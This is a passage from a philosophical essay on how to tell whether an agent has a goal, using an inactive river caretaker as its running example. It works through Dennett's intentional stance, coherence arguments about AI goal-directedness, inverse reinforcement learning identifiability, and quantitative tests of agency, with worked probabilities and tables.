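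Other philosophers have argued that valuing something is often not a matter of promoting it. T. M. Scanlon observes that a person who values friendship has reason above all to be a good friend, and that betraying one friend to make several new ones would not show that they value it. Elizabeth Anderson argues that different things should be valued in different ways, people with respect, for example, and a painting with attention. Someone who loves a painting may spend an hour looking at it without wanting more paintings to exist.

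Lewis thought he could describe honouring without treating it as something separate. In letters to Pettit in 1991, he suggested that keeping clean hands is just another value, which a person can try to realise in her own case. On this view, Clara has a goal after all, namely not being a traitor herself.

In *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, Hurley gives reasons to doubt this. He distinguishes two senses in which a person's action brings something about. If Clara keeps a promise, she brings it about that she keeps it, but only in the weak sense in which anyone who does something brings it about that she does it. It doesn't follow that she kept the promise in order to produce that result. But if she donates to famine relief, her reason for donating is to prevent famine. Hurley thinks people often keep promises out of respect for the person they promised, and that such actions bring something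 about only in the weaker sense.

We can test Lewis's description by supposing that keeping the secret will strain Clara so much that she will betray five other friends next year. If her goal is to commit as few betrayals as possible, she should reveal the secret now. Many people who value loyalty would refuse to reveal it. Lewis could say that Clara has a narrower goal, which is not to betray this friend today. But that goal matches her action so closely that it explains little, whereas her respect for her friend explains why she keeps the secret, defends him when others mock him, and visits him in hospital.

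If Hurley is right, an agent can care about something without choosing its actions for their outcomes. Clara's loyalty explains much of what she does, and she would behave differently without it. But she isn't a consequentialist agent in her dealings with her friend, and a more loyal world isn't her goal, since she selects no action to bring it about.

The same reasoning could excuse some caretakers. Suppose one of them values the river's wildness and thinks people should stop managing it. She would see turning the wheel as interference, so she leaves the sluice shut out of respect for the river, just as Clara keeps quiet out of respect for her friend.

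The unmoved caretaker's case is different, because she says she values a clean river. She might honour that value by never pouring paint into the water, even when the river is already so dirty that one more tin would make no difference. If she carries her old paint ten miles to the depot for this reason, the people watching the sluice have missed some evidence of what she values. But refusing to pollute the river doesn't require her to leave the sluice shut. People who honour a value usually promote it too when they can do so easily and without violating anything. If Clara could prevent the five betrayals with one harmless word and didn't bother, we would suspect that she cared more about her own record than about loyalty.

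### Valuism and life goals

Valuism is a philosophy of life whose followers try to notice what they intrinsically value, meaning what they value for its own sake, and then act effectively to increase it. Valuists don't assume that people's choices reveal these values, since a person may prefer one snack to another without intrinsically valuing either, and habit and imitation explain much of what people do.

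A valuist could therefore accept that the unmoved caretaker is sincere. He would tell her that she has noticed what she values and now needs to act on it. Valuism is advice about how to live, not a definition of valuing, so her inaction doesn't refute it.

There are respectable reasons for refusing to be a valuist, even though "I don't pursue what I value" sounds like confessing to a fault. Some people's intrinsic values are cruel, and the rest of us would prefer that they didn't pursue them effectively. A traditionalist might think that societies do better when people follow custom than when each person pursues her own values. Clara refuses because she doesn't think loyalty is something to increase by whatever means work. A valuist could reply that Clara intrinsically values her own loyalty, but this repeats Lewis's suggestion and has the same problems.

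None of these reasons applies to the unmoved caretaker. She doesn't think her value is cruel, and no custom or loyalty keeps her at home. Like many people, she might simply not organise her life around what she says she values.

In one demanding sense, a life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and has successfully set out to achieve as well as she can. She guards against losing interest in it, looks for better ways to pursue it, and doesn't confine it to one role or to working hours. Many people have only what we might call life plans. A doctor may care deeply about saving lives on her ward but never think about saving lives when she chooses a job or gives money away. Her work may mainly satisfy her own needs, such as status or interesting problems. People like this can achieve a lot without any life goals.

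Some life goals are ideals to live up to rather than outcomes to produce. Someone can aim to be a good parent, and judge herself each day by that ideal, without trying to maximise anything. This is close to what Pettit calls honouring. A caretaker could likewise aim to be a faithful guardian of the river, but it is hard to imagine someone being a faithful guardian without ever opening the sluice.

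People can also be wrong about whether they have a life goal. Someone may like the idea of caring about a cause and arrange her life so that she can keep believing she cares, while her actions serve her need for comfort or approval. This may be the best explanation of the unmoved caretaker, because it allows her to be sincere. If so, we would expect her to enjoy speaking about the river at village meetings and to change the subject when somebody mentions the sluice. If she cheerfully tells visitors that she could clean the river in a minute and never has, the explanation looks much weaker.

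However, the lack of a life goal can't explain her inaction on its own. People without life goals still make breakfast, answer letters and do small favours for causes they care about only a little. The caretaker would only have to walk for a minute to open the sluice, so even a passing wish for cleaner water would make it worthwhile.

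## Doing nothing as the pursuit of a goal

If the caretaker never goes to the sluice, even on a passing wish for clean water, perhaps she has a different goal. She may want to keep the sluice shut or to spend her mornings indoors, and either way she succeeds every day. But an observer can give the same explanation for anything that stays where it is, including inanimate objects such as chairs.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

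In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just a matter of behaving in ways that people can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance.

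The lectern in his lecture room looks like a counterexample. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that the strategy doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its belief and desire to fit. It does help in chess, where a player usually has a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win can narrow the options to those few without knowing anything about the player's brain.

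Dennett argues that this reflects something real, not only our ignorance. Martians with a perfect grasp of physics could predict a stockbroker's every movement without supposing that he wants anything. But when the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians would miss that these different movements are all ways of placing the order.

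The caretaker could do many things to keep the sluice shut, such as padlocking the wheel or arguing with a neighbour who means to turn it. If she would do such things when the need arose, she fits a pattern that the lectern doesn't. Otherwise, saying that she wants the sluice shut is as uninformative as saying that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the world.

Unlike the lectern, the caretaker talks. Dennett calls a person's freely given word the best evidence of what that person desires, though he warns that language can make desires sound more precise than they are. A man who orders baked beans, for example, has no answer if the waiter asks how many. The caretaker's word misleads in a different way. An observer who believes it will correctly predict what she says at the next village meeting, but will wrongly predict every morning that she is about to open the sluice.

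Dennett accepts that the strategy sometimes gives no clear answer, for example when people seem to deceive themselves. He thinks two rival interpretations may then do about equally well, and there may be no fact about exactly what the person wants. This is close to Schwitzgebel's answer that she "kind of" wants a clean river, although Dennett reaches it by asking what predicts her behaviour.

His discussion of thermostats suggests why inactive agents are so hard to interpret. We could say that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but if an engineer attached the same device to a water tank or a train, we would have to say it wants something else. Suppose she also lets it see when occupants are shivering, teaches it enough geography to expect cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and enables it to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to interpret the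 device as concerned with anything except the temperature of a room. Doing many different things for an end leaves few plausible interpretations of what an agent wants, so an agent that only waits leaves nearly all of them open.

### A utility function for waiting

The lectern's desire was invented for that one object, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses a general recipe that assigns a goal to any agent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies this recipe to a creature that only twitches on the ground.

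The recipe starts from the agent's policy. Take every possible history, meaning a complete record of what the agent observes and does. A history gets a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the caretaker's policy is to wait every day, whatever happens. Then for any history h:

U(h) = 1 if she waits on every day in h, and 0 otherwise

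The expected utility of always waiting is:

EU(always wait) = Σ U(h) × P(h | always wait)

The weather and the river may vary, but every history that can occur while she follows this policy contains only waiting. Each of these histories has a utility of 1, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the policy's expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can do better. A policy with a probability q of opening the sluice at some point has an expected utility of 1 − q.

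It matters that the recipe scores whole histories, because waiting might not be the caretaker's best policy if she earned a point for each day she waited. Suppose a flood will kill her on the tenth day unless she opens the sluice on the first. With daily points, she would lose one point by opening it and could then collect thousands more by waiting. When the recipe scores the whole history, opening the sluice once reduces her score to 0 for good.

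So the unmoved caretaker perfectly pursues a goal other than the one she professes. The table compares the two goals for a single day, leaving out the minute's effort.

| What happens | Utility if her goal is to wait | Utility if her goal is a clean river |
|---|---|---|
| She waits and the river is clean | 1 | 1 |
| She waits and the river is dirty | 1 | 0 |
| She opens the sluice and the river is clean | 0 | 1 |
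| She opens the sluice and the river is dirty | 0 | 0 |

The chance of a clean river is 0.7 if she opens the sluice and 0.2 if she doesn't. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 1 for the first goal and 0.2 for the second, while opening the sluice has 0 and 0.7. Because the first goal doesn't depend on the state of the river, she should still wait to achieve it even if she learns that opening the sluice is certain to clean the water, or certain to poison it. If her goal were a clean river, she should open the sluice in the first case and wait in the second.

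The recipe doesn't even give her the goal of keeping the sluice shut. Suppose a neighbour comes to turn the wheel. A woman who wanted the sluice shut would have a reason to go out and stop him, but under the recipe she has a reason to stay in, because going out wouldn't count as waiting. Shah makes a similar point about a robot that twitches because its motors run on random numbers. It won't guard its power supply to keep itself twitching. If it breaks down, the recipe gives it a utility function that ranks breaking down at that moment highest.

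Shah was arguing against the claim that highly intelligent machines must pursue goals. The case for that claim starts from coherence arguments, which are meant to show that anyone who avoids all losses of a certain kind must be maximising expected utility. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. She will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she has the fruit she started with and less money. A highly intelligent machine wouldn't make such mistakes so, on this argument, it must be pursuing goals. Shah's recipe shows that this doesn't follow, because an agent that only twitches also maximises the expected value of some utility function.

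Grace gives a human example of the same freedom. Paying to fly to Paris and then paying again to get home doesn't show that a traveller is irrational, because she may have wanted to visit Paris and come back.

One repair is to allow only utility functions that depend on the final state of the world, not on who did what along the way. If all that counts is whether the river ends up clean, always waiting is the caretaker's best policy only if she doesn't care about the river or prefers it dirty. The claim that she maximises expected utility now rules something out. But the restriction also excludes Clara, who keeps her friend's secret even when revealing it would prevent five betrayals, because she cares who does the betraying. Shah thinks anyone who wants this restriction needs a separate reason for it.

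### Three caretakers who behave alike

In following the recipe, we assume the caretaker is rational and look only for what she might want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer when the agent's rationality is also unknown.

Their paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to infer a person's "reward function" from her behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how well it serves what she wants. They add a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then a pair fits her behaviour when:

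p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't arisen, so watching for longer can't help. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that we can choose a planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it gets.

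At least three descriptions of the caretaker therefore fit her waiting.

| How she chooses | What she wants | Why she waits |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the action with the highest score | To wait, so waiting scores 1 and opening scores 0 | Waiting scores higher |
| She takes the action with the lowest score | A clean river, so opening scores 0.7 and waiting scores 0.2 | Waiting scores lower |
| She follows the rule "wait", whatever the scores | Nothing, so both actions score 0 | The rule ignores the scores |

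Nobody will believe that the second caretaker wants a clean river and reliably does what serves it worst. But watching her make breakfast wouldn't refute this description. If she gets herself tea and toast, we could say that she hates tea and toast and is just as perverse about breakfast. If we reverse both what a person wants and how she chooses, our description still fits everything she ever does.

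This would be a serious problem for a neighbour who wanted to do what she would like. He loses 0.5 on her behalf if he leaves the sluice shut when she wants the river clean, or opens it when she wants the river dirty. If he tosses a coin, his expected loss is 0.25 in either case. That is half the worst possible loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann, applying an earlier theorem, show that no policy can guarantee him a smaller loss.

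Other kinds of ambiguity are milder. Doubling all the numbers in a reward function, or adding 3 to each, changes neither which actions are best nor which preferences the function represents. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a larger family of reward functions that an observer can't tell apart. Suppose we assign any number to each situation. Whenever the caretaker moves, we add the number for the situation she enters to her reward and subtract the number for the one she leaves. If being at home has the number 5 and being at the river has 0, she loses 5 on the way out and gains 5 on the way back. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a round trip adds nothing, so her best policy doesn't change. An observer who sees only her policy can't tell whether these adjustments are part of what she wants.

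*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under the most common assumptions about how people choose, and how far real behaviour can depart from those assumptions before the inferences go wrong. These results are useful to an observer who knows roughly how the caretaker makes decisions, but she can't use them to choose which rough account to start from.

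### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the perverse caretaker.

They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of a planner and a reward function that fits the caretaker contains enough information to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. We can build both the "wait, whatever the scores" description and one on which she wants only to do what she does by adding a few instructions to the policy. Both are therefore about as simple as any description that fits her can be. We can also turn a description of a sensible caretaker who wants a clean river into one of a perverse caretaker who wants a dirty river by adding only two minus signs.

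A description that most people would find reasonable is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable description has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A reasonable description therefore contains information about the person judging as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that reasonable descriptions are longer is informal, and they call the claim a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which their favourite description takes a single character.

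Even when we look at the caretaker's whole life, simplicity gives us little reason to say that she wants anything. She bakes bread, catches trains and pays her bills. "She wants bread and knows how to get it" seems far simpler than a list of every movement she makes in the kitchen, but we can use the same shortcut without saying that she wants bread. We can say that she follows the rule "do what a competent woman who wanted bread would do", and then deny that she wants any. The two descriptions are almost the same length, because it takes hardly any space to specify whether she has a want or follows a rule.

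Yet people judge one another's wants all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. These assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. Dennett makes one in his intentional stance, where he starts by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational and makes allowances only as circumstances require. His assumption is enough to reject the perverse caretaker, but not to choose between the woman who wants to wait and the one who follows a rule.

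Revealed preference theory makes a stronger assumption, that a person preferred whatever she chose. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption is often acceptable but easy to take too far. Someone who misses a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to miss it. They also doubt that we can settle the matter by asking people how rational they are, because their answers change with something as trivial as question order.

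One promising approach is to study people in tasks where we already know what they want. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which repeats Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, researchers have used such tasks to estimate how people's wants produce their actions. The water company could pay the caretaker to play a game with levers and see whether she pulls the ones that win money. If she does, she can presumably turn a want into action, so she would be less likely to sit at home if she wanted a clean river. This also requires the modest assumption that she is about as competent with rivers as with money.

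### When a goal earns its place

Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's logic is sound but thinks Shah misses a connection between expected utility and goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he argues that a system seems goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, not whenever such a model is possible.

"Best" could mean easiest for the person making the prediction. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what we would do in its position if we were trying to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. For the twitching robot, we could write a program that models the whole universe and picks actions to achieve the goal of doing whatever the robot does. A program that just prints "twitch" repeatedly would be shorter and would predict the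 robot equally well.

The same test rules out the goal that Shah's recipe assigns to the unmoved caretaker, because a program that prints "stays in" predicts that caretaker's behavior perfectly. That program would fail for the caretaker who is waiting for high water. To predict when she will open the sluice, we would need a program that keeps track of the river and of what opening the sluice would do, so a model with a goal helps us predict her behavior in a way that a list of idle mornings doesn't.

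Shah objects that many people, including his own relatives, find it easiest to understand a laptop by supposing that it is pursuing some goal, yet they shouldn't conclude that it may try to take over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by what is easiest for a particular observer. The shortest-program version avoids it, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed the few lines it takes to describe one woman's dealings with one sluice. Fernandez's test is therefore more reliable for agents that do a lot.

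### Whether it helps to look inside

Grace thinks Shah's recipe overlooks what goes on inside the agent. She calls the twitching creature Alex. An observer can find a utility function that makes Alex's twitches ideal, but Alex may have preferences of its own, and they may conflict with one another or with the twitching. If Alex can notice such a conflict and change itself, it has a reason to change, even though no observer could fault its behaviour.

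Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple are enjoying sitting there. The second couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. Grace concludes that pressure to resolve inner conflicts tends to make agents more goal-directed, since an agent that works for a goal one day and against it the next wastes much of its effort.

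Her example of waste is an imaginary assistant that pays five dollars a week for a gym membership. It agrees to pay seven for a version with morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays six dollars for less than it had for five. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the assistant cares only about money and gym access, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

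If the caretaker has a preference for clean water that conflicts with her habits, she should be under pressure too. She might start opening the sluice or stop caring about clean water. But according to AI Impacts, this kind of pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the conflict, loses enough by it to make it a priority, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. The caretaker may fail any of these conditions. Grace also notes that human beings are still inconsistent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be very strong. Twenty years without opening the sluice are therefore weak evidence that the caretaker's preferences and habits don't conflict.

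Shah replied in the comments under Grace's post that he had been disputing a different step, because he denies that coherence arguments can establish that an intelligent agent must care about anything. He agrees that if we assume an agent cares about something fairly simple, we can use these arguments to work out how it should pursue it. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, where some drive towards an outcome at least sometimes affects what an agent does, from strongly having them, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that agents that weakly have goals may be under pressure to have them strongly, though neither he nor Grace claimed to know how strong that pressure is.

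This agreement does not settle whether the unmoved caretaker has goals. Shah describes an agent much like her, which could in principle predict how each of its actions would change the world, but this knowledge has no effect on what it does. He thinks nobody would build such an agent, but no theorem rules it out. Others have pointed out that training a machine by rewarding results weeds out a preference for doing nothing in particular. That is a good reason to expect a machine trained this way to have goals, but it is an extra premise of the kind Shah asks for, and it does not obviously apply to the caretaker.

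Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection to Grace's argument. Her answer depends on preferences that exist inside an agent apart from its behaviour, but she explains these preferences as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the "health points" of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points reach zero. People also die if they suffer enough damage, and one could prove theorems about health points. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

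Daniel Kokotajlo replied that doctors would be delighted with a proof that health points were the best way to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, which suggests that the two disagree less about the formula than about its uses. A utility function may summarize well how someone trades one thing for another, but it won't show which part of the unmoved caretaker is disconnected from the rest.

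### The robot that shoots at blue things

A system can also appear to pursue a goal that it doesn't have. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at whatever appears blue enough in the camera image. Anyone watching it would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

Suppose we put the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. If the robot wanted there to be less blue, it should destroy the projector, but it keeps firing uselessly at the hologram. If we fit its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots at yellow things, and it does nothing to stop us fitting the lens. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders may have wanted to get rid of blue things, but they gave it a rule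 to fire its laser at whatever looks blue through its camera.

A reader of the essay points out that the robot isn't a consequentialist, because its decisions don't depend on how they would affect the future. It fires whether or not firing removes anything blue. The unmoved caretaker's decisions about the sluice don't depend on their effects either, since she stays in whether or not opening it would clean the river.

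The resemblance is even closer in another version of the story. Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but has no access to its code. The module concludes that it is on a quest to destroy blue things. After we fit the lens, it is horrified to find itself shooting at yellow ones, and can't understand why it has lost the will to pursue its quest. It may be entirely sincere, but nothing it thinks affects the laser. If the caretaker is built like this, her speeches about the river come from a part of her that has no influence on her movements.

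Behaviour alone may not tell us whether a robot works this way. Wei Dai suggests replacing the robot with a simple consequentialist one that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and has the goal of there being no blue cells. It might fire at exactly the same moments as Alexander's robot. It does have a goal, but it isn't clear what a goal about grid cells amounts to in a world that isn't a grid.

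For this reason, *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* distinguishes the goals an agent represents from the goals an observer infers from its behaviour. The essay rejects the argument that every agent has a utility function because one can describe any agent. If a function is too complicated for an agent to represent, it can't be what the agent desires, even if it fits everything the agent does. That would exclude many of the functions that Shah's recipe produces, but not the caretaker's, because anybody can represent "always wait". We would still have to find out whether she has that aim.

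Ngo's account of agency also looks at how a system thinks. He distinguishes the goals that designers or evolution selected a system to achieve from the goals the system itself has. Insects, for example, help build elaborate societies without knowing it. To judge whether a system has goals of its own in the full sense, he looks for six traits, each of which comes in degrees. The table applies these traits to the unmoved caretaker and to Alexander's original robot.

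| Trait | The unmoved caretaker, at the sluice | The blue-shooting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Yes | No |
| Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action | Yes, she could list several | No |
| Consequentialism: it decides by the value of the outcomes | She ranks the outcomes but doesn't decide by them | No |
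| Scale: its choices respond to distant and long-term effects | No | No |
| Coherence: all of it works towards the plan it judges best | No | It has no plan |
| Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change | She has no plan in progress to adapt | No |

Ngo doesn't claim that the list is precise or complete, and the entries for the caretaker are only estimates. The list is still more informative than a utility function. Judged by the list, the caretaker has much of what an agent needs to have a clean river as a goal, and the robot has almost none of it. But she lacks any connection between judging a plan best and carrying it out.

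### What a claim about her goal has to rule out

Attributing a goal to the caretaker says something substantial about her only if the observer states in advance what would count against it. The observer can't choose the goal afterwards to match whatever the caretaker did, and must also specify how sensibly the caretaker pursues what she wants. The goal should then imply that some change in the effects of the caretaker's actions would change what she does. Numerical and causal measures of goal-directedness try to make this dependence precise.

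The claim "She wants the sluice shut" can meet this standard. It predicts that, if she is reasonably sensible, she will return the water company's card when failing to return it would open the gate, and that she will object when the neighbour comes up the path. If she lets the gate open both times, we should drop the claim. "She wants to wait" predicts nothing if it means only that she will do whatever she does. If it means that she dislikes getting up, it predicts that she will also put off digging the garden, which we can check.

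The claim that the caretaker wants a clean river is harder to defend. If she wants one and has ordinary good sense, she should be expected to open the sluice, but she doesn't. An observer who wants to keep the claim has to say that she chooses badly about the river, although she chooses well about bread and trains. That could be true, for example if her words came from something like the robot's side module. But the observer then needs to describe the fault well enough to predict where else it would show up, or what would repair it.

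## Tests for whether a system has a goal

An observer who has watched the caretaker for ten mornings could explain her behavior as an attempt to get a clean river or as the result of following a fixed rule such as "stay in". He can compare the two explanations by asking which would have better predicted what she did on those mornings.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system an agent when an observer describes it by the goal it pursues, and a device when he describes it by a rule that links what it perceives to what it does. An observer can describe anything in either way, so he gives the two descriptions equal odds at the start and then applies Bayes' rule:

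P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

He doesn't know which goal or which rule to look for, so each description covers many possibilities and he averages over them.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well without searching ahead, is easier to describe as an agent. "It wants to win" is short, whereas a full description of how the network reacts to the board would be a huge list of numbers.

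To test the method, Orseau and his co-authors moved a triangle around a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons in it. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules specified what to do when facing a wall, a balloon or an empty square. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device description fitted far better. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. A system can also pursue a goal badly and still count as an agent. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, and the ratio was almost 100,000. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route.

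The unmoved caretaker has only two options each morning, so the calculation is easy. Suppose the observer thinks she follows a rule but he has no idea what it is. On the first morning, he gives her a 1/2 chance of staying in. After seeing her stay in once, he raises the chance to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 on the tenth morning. Multiplying these together gives a 1/11 chance that she stays in on all ten mornings.

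Now suppose he thinks that she wants a clean river and takes the best action except when she slips, but he doesn't know how often she slips. Opening the sluice is the best action every morning, so he has to count ten slips. The chance of a slip is 1/2 on the first morning, 2/3 on the second, and so on, and multiplying these chances again gives 1/11. Both descriptions therefore give her behavior the same probability, and the probability that she is an agent pursuing a clean river is still 1/2.

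The rule and the clean-river goal tie because the method allows any rate of slips, including a slip every time. A woman who always slips is the perverse caretaker from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If the observer assumes that she gets things right at least half the time, the chance of her record under the clean-river goal drops to 1 in 11,264, and the rule becomes 1,024 times as likely as that goal.

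### Changing what the sluice does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of test works poorly when a system has very few possible behaviours, because even the shortest description of a goal is no shorter than a list of what the system does. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will stop the water, so an observer might mistake it for an agent that wants the water stopped.

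"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this test.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. A quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 0.7 chance of getting it:

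0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

A mouse that goes left has a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has learned about the change, whereas a mouse that always turns right will keep doing so.

We can apply the same test to the sluice. Suppose a factory upstream starts releasing waste behind the gate. This swaps the chances of a clean river, to 0.2 if the caretaker opens the sluice and 0.7 if she doesn't. The water company tells her, and she believes it. A woman who wanted a clean river would have opened the sluice before the change and would stay in after it. The unmoved caretaker stays in both times. Staying in after the change doesn't by itself count against her wanting a clean river. But because she does the same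 thing in both cases, her behaviour at the sluice doesn't depend on which choice is more likely to keep the river clean.

A single reversal doesn't justify this conclusion about everyone who stays in. The divided caretaker also stays in both times, because raising the chance of a clean river by 0.5 doesn't make up for her brother's flooded field and a minute's effort. She would open the sluice only if that raised the chance by more than 0.61. If the company improved the gate so that opening it made a clean river certain, the chance would rise by 0.8, and she would go. Similarly, a woman who thinks a clean river is worth 90 seconds of effort would spend a minute on the sluice if that raised the chance by more than two thirds. The experimenter should therefore test the whole range of effects, because only someone who stays in throughout is like the unmoved caretaker.

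If a caretaker does respond, she may still care about the river only as a means to something else, such as the money anglers pay her to fish there. Kenton and colleagues test for this by breaking the link between the two. Suppose the anglers sign a contract to pay her whether or not the river is clean. If she then stops responding to what the sluice does, she was opening it for the money. They also check whether a response depends on the action having any effect. If someone disconnects the wheel from the gate and tells the caretaker, but she still turns the wheel whenever she hears bad news about the river, she isn't turning it to clean the water.

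By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is usually true of a machine that learns by trial and error and stops learning before anyone uses it.

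The unmoved caretaker may have got her habit in a similar way. Suppose her mother taught her never to touch the sluice because the water would have flooded the school. Her mother would have taught her something else if the school had stood on a hill. The habit then came from her mother's goal of protecting the school, and the daughter may keep it long after the school has moved.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls "functional agency" on this definition. Functional agency concerns what a system does rather than what, if anything, it experiences, so the test doesn't settle whether the caretaker has a desire in Strawson's sense, which depends on what she is disposed to feel.

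The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If he leaves out the anglers' money, he will conclude that a caretaker who opens the sluice for the money values the river for its own sake. He must also be able to make changes that matter to the caretaker and that she can learn about. A caretaker who wrongly believes the gate is broken won't respond to any change in what it does.

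### Scoring behaviour against a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize Kenton's test on two further grounds. The test requires the experimenter to decide which variables describe how the world works and which describe events within it, and the same story about a mouse can contain an agent or no agent depending on that decision. The test also gives only a yes or a no, while their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, gives a number.

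The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function. For each level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, the observer works out the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies show how agents with the goal would behave at different levels of competence. He then finds the one that best predicts what the system does. The score is how much better it predicts than the assumption that the system acts at random:

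score = the highest value, over all b, of the average of [log P(action | b) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and b measures how strongly the goal guides choice. When there are several decisions, the observer adds up the terms for each. For a single choice, the probability of an action is:

P(action | b) = exp(b × EU(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(b × EU) over all the actions

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 doesn't change the scores, because the best value of b falls to a tenth of what it was.

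For the caretaker, suppose a clean river is worth 1 and ignore the minute's effort. Opening the sluice adds 0.5 to the chance of a clean river, so the formula becomes:

P(open) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5b))

If b is 0, the river does not influence her and she is as likely to open the sluice as not. The larger b is, the more surprising it is that she stays in.

| b | Chance that she opens the sluice on a given morning | Chance that she stays in for ten mornings | Compared with b = 0 |
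|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.0000000006 | about 1.7 million times less likely |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.000002 | about 490 times less likely |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | – |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.04 | about 45 times more likely |
| −4 | 0.12 | 0.28 | about 290 times more likely |

Ten mornings of staying in are therefore strong evidence against a goal that guides her with a b of 2, but hardly any evidence against a very weak influence. They are only about 1.3 times less likely at a b of 0.1 than at a b of 0.

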